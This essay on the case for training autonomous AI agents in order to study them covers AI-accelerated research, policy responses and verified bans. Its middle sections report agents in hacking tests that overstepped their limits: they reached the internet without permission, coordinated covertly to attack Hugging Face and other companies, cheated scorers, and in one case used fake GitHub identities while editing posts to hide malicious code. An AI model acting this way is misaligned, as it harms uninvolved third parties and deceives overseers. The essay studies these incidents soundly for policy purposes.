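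On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction, so the break-ins were at most part of the reason for the proposal. Britain had also hosted the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, when the leading AI products were chatbots.

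### Inside Anthropic

Few people outside AI companies can check whether AI is close to improving itself. The most detailed public evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

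The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of the speedup is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

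Internal access mattered for this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible.

But the public cannot examine most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings depended on redacted material. It warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which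 a government would particularly want when judging how long the acceleration might last.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what outsiders can miss. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

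The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the timing does not prove it.

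Anthropic can use all of this evidence to prepare, but others received only a conclusion, a range and a description of what was missing. A government can still use that to plan for faster progress, though it cannot check the reasoning or work out which bottleneck to watch. Most of the public will have learned even less. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

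Publishing everything could also do harm, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research would help others do the same. Companies could more safely show the details in confidence to a trusted outside body, but outside reviewers currently need the companies' permission. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour, but METR's review was to be brief and limited to specific questions.

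METR has since documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams go further and want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, because no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

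Companies sometimes share more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR reported few important redactions. In December, Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss, as OpenAI had already done. Pretraining loss is often expressed as perplexity, the measure that Pachocki had proposed for comparing models. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data. Developers could keep publishing these figures even if they did not train models to act as agents.

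### What governments cannot yet measure

Often, no government has seen the most capable models. The June executive order applies to models that a company plans to release to others. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of public ones. The institute wants companies to disclose any model that matches or exceeds their best so far, even if they never intend to release it.

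Even if governments could see the models, they would not know how companies use them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds that the existing data are mainly benchmark scores, mostly for software engineering. These scores do not show how much research AI does in practice, whether it helps safety teams as much as other teams, or how often human reviewers miss its errors.

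Chan and colleagues propose tracking the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If agents at a company produce 1,000 changes a day that need checking and staff properly check 800, the gap is 200. If the agents' output then doubles but staff can still check only 800, the gap grows to 1,200. A benchmark might show that the agents had become more productive, but not that staff were now checking less than half of their work.

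The paper recommends confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. Promising measures to report include how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert the research process, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their research spending goes to capital rather than people. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year so that officials can measure such things without relying on open letters and companies' private studies.

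Most of these figures would describe agents at work, so no one could collect them if agents did not exist. But collecting them does not require training a more autonomous model. Companies already hold some of the records and could start keeping others. As of late 2026, governments seem to lack access to evidence about existing agents more than they lack agents to study.

### Would anyone act on the evidence?

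Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has argued that there is no workable plan for reacting once people realise that dangerous capabilities have arrived. He expects developers either to carry on towards disaster, perhaps by training their models in ways that defeat the tools meant to inspect them, or to recognise that they are in deep trouble and slow down drastically. In the second case, he would rather people work now on hard limits to capability and on different approaches to AI. He accepts that tests could help people set such limits and check that developers obey them, but does not expect that to be their main use.

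This objection changes the earlier calculation, in which waiting was worth 7.5 billion pounds when lawmakers could still prevent 80 billion in damage. That figure assumed they were certain to act on what they learned. If there is only a 50% chance that they act, waiting is worth 3.75 billion, which is less than the 5 billion from acting at once. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance that they act is above two-thirds.

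Events in 2026 partly support Soares. When agents broke into outside systems, the United States had no agency ready to investigate, and the EU had a law that may not apply. When METR found that AI was speeding up AI research, American officials had no agreed threshold for responding.

Defenders can reply that the lack of a plan is a reason to make one, and that a plan needs measurements. Beth Barnes argued this in 2023, when she proposed that companies agree in advance which test results should trigger stronger safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, although most such commitments are voluntary. IFP proposes that governments do something similar by identifying the kinds of automated research most likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff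 to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The June export controls show that a government with the legal power to act can do so quickly.

Such a plan still needs someone to determine whether a company has crossed the line. Anthropic described 1.97 as "not yet" two, which shows why the company should not decide this itself. Evidence from agents still has some value despite Soares's objection, but the objection means that how useful the next generation of agents will be as evidence depends on institutions that mostly do not exist yet.

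### Restrictions made in advance

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it was widely used. In October 1995, countries meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The International Committee of the Red Cross had been convening experts on the subject since 1989. Lasers had not yet blinded large numbers of soldiers in any war, but doctors knew enough about how lasers damage the retina to predict the weapons' effects.

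The protocol counts against the claim that good rules must wait for evidence from a technology in use. It is weaker evidence that nobody needs to build the technology, because several countries had already developed such weapons and a Chinese company was offering one for sale that year. The protocol also does not forbid countries from developing them, so it is more like restricting agents than withholding agentic training.

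Human cloning is a closer precedent for withholding. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within a year, European countries opened for signature a treaty banning human cloning, and many countries passed laws of their own. Nobody had cloned a person, so lawmakers acted on evidence from another species, much as an AI regulator might act on experiments with small or deliberately flawed models.

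Defenders of the preparedness case can reply that these bans were unusually easy to agree on. Few people doubted what a blinding laser would do, and few businesses would lose money if nobody used one. Experts still disagree about whether agents will cause the worst harms, and many companies already depend on agents. That disagreement is a good reason to want evidence from real agents, but evidence would not remove every obstacle. An inspector can easily recognise a blinded soldier but may be unable to tell what kind of training a data centre is doing. IFP recommends building a data centre designed to allow such checks.

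## What it costs to build agents in order to study them

Premise 5 of the preparedness case is that what people learn by building agents outweighs the downsides. Some of these downsides became visible between July and September 2026, when four AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents under test had acted against real companies and people.

All the tests measured hacking ability. A common kind is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide secret text on a practice computer and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model to hack, because they want to measure the model's full ability.

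### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was the most serious. In July, the company was running a test called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck reached the internet without permission, exchanged messages that OpenAI had not meant to allow, and looked for answers on other companies' computers. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

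Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test's scorer also checks how an agent got its answer, and they told the others. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*), and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected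 machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, according to an update to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool flagged the same activity, and on-call staff let the test continue. In early July, the agents caused an outage. Security staff then fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed testing to resume. OpenAI later calculated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It had been using such monitoring on much of its other work, but not on these tests.

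### A test environment left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records from 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). A fourth came to light in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

| Model | What went wrong | Known harm |
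|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It copied credentials and user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a real public software repository | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It could not reach its target and looked for others online | It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real |
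| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It tried to abandon the task but had no way to do so | It broke into outside systems |

Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the four misconfigured environments. They were connected to the internet, although Claude had no internet access according to the prompts. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23 and notified the companies involved. The first two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

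At first, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It revised that view in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its record with changed evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

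Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular. Meta's model, Muse Spark, exploited a security flaw at another company after a configuration error gave it internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta confirmed the incident on August 5 without describing the damage, but promised a full account after its investigation. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google informed the companies and changed its testing procedures, according to *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

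Irregular was involved in all of these cases, so they are not independent evidence that test environments often fail. A careful check of one firm's network settings might have prevented every one of them. The cases are better evidence of how agents behave, because models from three developers acted in much the same way once they had a connection.

### Fake identities on GitHub

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It left the internet connection open because the agents needed to download tools and the testers wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the same models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations.

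In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

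AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28. They ended all the runs within an hour, cut off internal access to the most capable models and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. Anthropic's first search had found harmful conduct in only six of 141,006 runs. These figures cover different models and tasks, so they do not show how often any one model misbehaves, but they suggest that the danger of a test depends heavily on its design. AISI's agents had open access to the internet and a very hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

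### Pauses and stricter tests

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026), a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

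OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever it trained or tested its stronger models with tools. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers.

Despite these measures, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

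In August, Anthropic's public position was that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had suspended its own riskier training environments for several weeks. By then, it had resumed its hacking tests and most of that training.

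Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to follow stricter rules:

- The test environment should have no internet connection by default, and testers should check this before every test.
- Testers should confirm that the task has a solution, since agents often look for forbidden routes when the permitted one is blocked.
- The prompt should set limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a rule even if someone has left a connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes a false statement.
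- A monitor should follow the agent's reasoning and actions during the test, and end the test if the agent exceeds its limits.

AISI halted its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work after making similar changes. It now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Some of the security work was unfinished when AISI published an update on October 1.

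### Lessons and damage

AISI argues that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour. The incidents taught researchers things that would have been hard to predict. OpenAI found that agents working on separate tasks had divided the work and adopted one another's goals. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". Others read the same messages and refused to take part. Anthropic discovered that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. Researchers could not have learned these things from a chatbot, so the findings support premise 2, that preparing for dangerous agents requires studying real ones.

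But many of the other lessons were ordinary precautions. Testers could have known before any accident to check that a sealed network is sealed and to watch a hacking test while it runs. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she was taken aback that the developers had not monitored their agents in real time, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

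The break-in also added more urgency than knowledge. OpenAI's staff had seen the unauthorised messages in May and could have studied them then, before the agents harmed any other company. Staff had let testing continue after the earlier warnings, whereas the company stopped training for two weeks after the break-in. That urgency was a real benefit, but Hugging Face suffered part of the damage without having agreed to take part in the research.

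Testing agents is dangerous partly because testers leave out protections that can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the scaffold and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, which testers had left out for this reason. Other protections interfere less with measurement. A monitor that ends a run only after the agent has broken the rules does not make the agent look weaker at the permitted task. Cutting off the internet makes some tests less realistic, but many hacking exercises don't need a connection. Most of the 2026 accidents could therefore probably have been avoided without losing much of what the tests were meant to measure.

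It is also unclear how much of the harm to attribute to studying agents. None of these companies had trained its agents mainly to study them. OpenAI's trouble began during training, when an agent left the first message for others on May 12. Parts of that training had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. A developer that intends to sell agents anyway runs these risks whether or not it tests them. For that developer, testing adds the risk of an accident during the test, but it may prevent a worse accident in a customer's office. If someone proposes to train an agent in order to learn from it, accidents during training also count as harm from the study.

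Researchers can do some of the follow-up work without putting anyone at risk. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible or had already occurred, then put it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. A second model simulated the results of the first model's actions, so its attacks could not reach a real computer. The first model tried to break out and attack the simulated companies, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave as much. AISI has since used simulations to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found it made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

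However, models may act differently when they recognize a simulation. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and each time they did, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result does not show whether they would have held back from a real target. Researchers may never find out without some realistic tests, but they can make a test realistic without connecting it to the internet.

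On balance, the incidents support studying agents that already exist, because the known harm was limited and the findings were useful. They give much weaker support for training more capable agents for study, because a stronger agent could do far more damage in the same accident, and the people running the test might still miss the warnings.

### Tests that show developers what to improve

Even a perfectly contained study could do harm by speeding up AI development. A good test of agents shows developers where their models fail. If the test is scored automatically, it is nearly a training environment, because it contains a task, a place to act and a score. A published result can also attract investment by showing that agents have become useful for a new kind of work.

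Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, faced this objection when it began funding agent benchmarks. It invited proposals in November 2023 and surveyed people about the risk that funding such work would accelerate AI development. Their opinions can help a funder decide, but they can't establish how much a benchmark speeds up development, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

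Open Philanthropy went ahead, and in 2025 it asked for harder tests, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It wanted to measure whether agents could automate AI research, carry out cyberattacks, adapt to hostile surroundings or undermine human oversight. Like Beth Barnes, it wanted results reliable enough to trigger safeguards agreed in advance. Two of the benchmarks it funded were LAB-Bench, which covers biology, and Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The British and American government institutes had already used both to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

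The 2025 call also shows how hard it is to separate measuring agents from improving them. Open Philanthropy preferred tests that give partial credit and let an agent learn from feedback as it works. Partial credit helps testers distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. It also makes long tasks better for training, since the model gets more than a single score at the end. Open Philanthropy asked designers to keep some tasks private to detect whether a model had trained on the published ones. This limits direct copying, but developers can still write similar tasks to train on.

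There is little direct evidence of acceleration. The best models scored below 2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when it appeared, and OpenAI soon reported 25% for its model o3. OpenAI had access to the benchmark, which illustrates the worry, but o3 also used much more computation per problem, and access does not prove that the benchmark guided o3's training.

By 2026, developers had little need for outsiders' ideas about what to train. That spring, Anthropic was making new training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. One more public benchmark would probably have made little difference to such a company. It could matter more to a smaller developer with few tasks of its own, and the first agent benchmarks may have mattered more in 2023, when developers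 had fewer to learn from.

Research on misbehaviour can also speed up agent development, because a safer agent is often more useful. OpenAI's work on helping models remember instructions over long runs reduces unwanted actions but also makes the models better at long jobs. Companies that sell agents would presumably do much of this work anyway, so safety research accounts for only part of the acceleration.

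Even if studying agents brings dangerous ones sooner, it can be worth doing if it speeds up defences by more. Suppose dangerous agents are 20 months away and adequate defences would take 24 months, which leaves people exposed for four months. If research cuts the time needed for defences to 18 months but dangerous agents arrive in month 17, the exposure falls to one month. If they arrive in month 12 instead, it rises to six months, and people would have been safer without the research. Christiano thought learning more about agents was worth the acceleration, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to calculate the actual exposure.

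Building an agent also creates risks that can outlast the research. Attackers can steal a model's trained weights, and Anthropic judged Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced ones. A trained ability is also hard to take back once other people have copies of the model. OpenAI could lock away its own copy of the research model, but it could not have recalled any that other people held.

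## How much preparedness is lost if no frontier developer trains autonomy

Developers could avoid most of these drawbacks by not training the agents. One objection to the preparedness case is that this would not make anyone less safe, because if nobody builds dangerous agents, there is nothing to prepare for. On this view, the case is circular because it justifies building agents by the need to defend against them.

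The objection holds only if nobody trains autonomous AI. Denmark decided in 1985 not to build nuclear power stations, but Danish officials still had to plan for an accident because two Swedish reactors stood at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. They could do this without a reactor of their own because they could ask Swedish engineers.

The loss of preparedness depends on whether one developer, all frontier developers, or everyone in the world abstains from training autonomy, the last under a ban that inspectors can check. In all three cases researchers could still study current agents, so the loss concerns later generations of agents.

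### If one developer abstains

If Google stopped giving its models agentic training, customers who wanted agents would buy them from Anthropic or OpenAI and would hardly notice a difference. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tied for first place on Epoch AI's general index of ability with 169 points, while Google's best had 166. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models trailed closed ones on this index by an average of 8 points, or about four months. At that rate, Google's three-point gap amounts to about six weeks.

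Researchers outside Google would therefore lose very little. They could still test agents from two other companies through the usual interfaces, and download open-weight agents to retrain them or examine their internals. Google's own researchers would lose more, because they could no longer study a frontier agent during its training unless a competitor let them.

The world would also gain very little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the whole United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at MIRI and want a worldwide halt, so they have a reason to stress how little a lone pause achieves. But the index scores suggest that a single company's pause would gain even less time.

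### If all frontier developers abstain

If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all stopped training AI agents, the next agents would come from companies slightly behind them. Several of those companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can measure how far behind they are.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) records when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

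Tests of hacking and of long tasks also give longer lags. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has few such networks, so it treats the second result as weaker evidence. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

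Public benchmarks may overstate how well open-weight models perform relative to closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months when the test data are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own office work also supports this. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

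Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. This assumes that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every five and a half months. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. At that rate, if the best public agents have a time horizon of 27 hours, agents 4.4 months behind them would have one of about 12 hours, and agents seven months behind about seven hours.

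For the first few months after the frontier developers stopped, they would still have better agents than anyone else was building, and their researchers could use those agents to prepare for what the followers were about to produce. After that, the followers would overtake them. Anyone could study the new open-weight agents as soon as they came out, but criminals could start using them at the same time.

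Defenders would mainly lose their head start, which AISI equates with the gap between closed and open models. If closed agents stopped improving, that head start would shrink to nothing, and the first agent to acquire a given dangerous ability might already have public weights.

A head start can be valuable because abilities sometimes appear suddenly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. Two newer OpenAI models, tested without their usual safeguards, succeeded in every completed run. Someone who had only GPT-5.6 Sol to test might have concluded that such a network was safe from agents. That mistake would do harm only if somebody later built an agent as good as the newer two, so the strength of the circularity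 objection here depends on how quickly the followers would build one on their own.

They might move more slowly without a leader to copy. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls such copying the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says that it significantly shortens their development times.

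If the leaders trained no new agents, the followers would have none to copy. The followers also have less computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

But it is hard to say how much slower followers would be. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies estimate how much time copying saves, and both have an interest in making it sound important. Followers could still copy the leaders' reasoning and then add agentic training by published methods. Copying may also matter least for the most dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why an earlier Moonshot model was so far behind at offensive hacking. If copying transfers hacking skill poorly, followers must have developed much of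 theirs themselves, and would lose less of it without a leader to copy.

The length of the delay also depends on which companies join. Moonshot is only three months behind and could reasonably count as a frontier developer. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. Going by their two guesses, adding the Chinese companies would make the delay about four times as long.

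Researchers could still do a good deal with the agents that remained. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 attack six versions of Firefox. The model studied repairs that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built working attacks for about $1,000 per version. The test helped software companies judge how quickly they need to deliver repairs, and it required no help from a frontier developer. Some of AISI's safety research needs access to weights, so for that purpose an open-weight agent several months behind could be a better subject than a frontier agent, though a worse one for finding out what agents will soon be able to do.

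### If a verified ban covers everyone

The circularity objection is strongest when the ban is worldwide and inspectors can tell whether people are obeying it. Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10^22. Epoch AI estimates that training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly six times the limit. Anyone who owned AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

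The agreement's limits on training would also largely halt progress in reasoning and science, which most proposals to withhold autonomy are meant to preserve. People could still use the AI systems they already had, including agents. Researchers could test those agents, monitor them and look for weaknesses in them, but the agents would have no successors.

Some preparedness research would become harder. The coalition would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible, but an experiment on how agentic training produces bad habits also teaches people how to do agentic training. Mehta and colleagues used 64 graphics processors to improve a coding agent, which is probably more than the agreement would allow in an unmonitored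 laboratory.

The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition for lifting them is that alignment researchers have built a record, over years, of solving the problems they meet. They would have to build that record on agents made before the ban. If the worst problems arise only in stronger systems, as Anthropic suggested in 2023, researchers could spend decades on the wrong problems. Scher and colleagues also mention a globally monitored AI project as a possible condition. Such a project could build stronger agents for study in one supervised place, which would bring back the preparedness case in a much more cautious form.

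A ban on autonomy alone would preserve more of AI's benefits than a limit on the size of training runs, but inspectors would find it harder to check. Forethought, which proposes restricting AI that can automate AI research, suggests testing a model's abilities regularly throughout training or placing supervisors inside each company. It argues that the rule could work without a precise list of forbidden abilities, as laws against fraud do, because only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs and the penalties could include prison. That argument is weaker for autonomy, because a company could openly train a reasoning model in a large run and someone else could later turn it into an agent in a much smaller one.

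Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a ban does not exist yet, and that better algorithms would make their limits less effective. They also expect some violations, and would respond with measures ranging from sanctions to efforts to disrupt the offending project. A government planning such a response would need to know how dangerous the offender's agent was, so some preparedness would be needed even under a good ban.

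### A day now against a day later

All three kinds of abstention might be temporary. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Paul Christiano, 2023) gives the main argument against a temporary halt. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models, and Christiano worried that spending only millions on turning those models into agents would create an overhang. Once agents became profitable, investment would surge, and progress that might have taken years would happen all at once. Developing agents earlier would use up the easy improvements while the models were still weak.

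His argument needs two numbers. Suppose that improving agents brings dangerous AI one day closer now, but uses up easy improvements and so slows later progress by c days. Each of those later days is worth v of today's days, because people can study more realistic systems and governments take the problem more seriously. Then, measured in today's days:

net benefit of speeding up by one day = c × v − 1

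Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 and v about 2, which makes the benefit 0.5 × 2 − 1, or zero. He was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9. If v is 2, the result ranges from a net loss of one day when c is 0 to a net gain of 0.8 days when c is 0.9. He also thought that v might often be much more than 2, and a v of 4 with c at 0.5 would give a net gain of one day. He described himself as ambivalent, which is consistent with his guesses producing both losses and gains.

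Delaying agents by one day gains a day now and loses c days later, so the net benefit is 1 − c × v, which is also zero with Christiano's central guesses. If c is 0.2, the delay gains 0.6 days, and if c is 0.9, it loses 0.8.

Both numbers have probably changed since 2023. Christiano noted that c must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding everything up by a day makes everything arrive a day earlier. He expected c to be higher in areas where investment was low and had more room to grow. Agents were such an area in 2023, but by 2026 they are among the industry's main products. Pushing them forward by another day therefore probably gives back less than half a day later, which weakens the case for speeding them up further. His v has probably risen, since governments now respond to events involving agents within days, and this strengthens the case.

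Withholding could recreate the situation that worried him. If frontier developers kept improving reasoning for three years but did no agentic training, they would have very capable models and a large overhang. Once one of them resumed agentic training, or someone stole the weights, agents could improve very quickly. So c may be higher for a long halt than for a small speed-up today. Multiplying a one-day formula by a thousand also wouldn't work, because the easy improvements left after a long halt depend on what else developers did during it.

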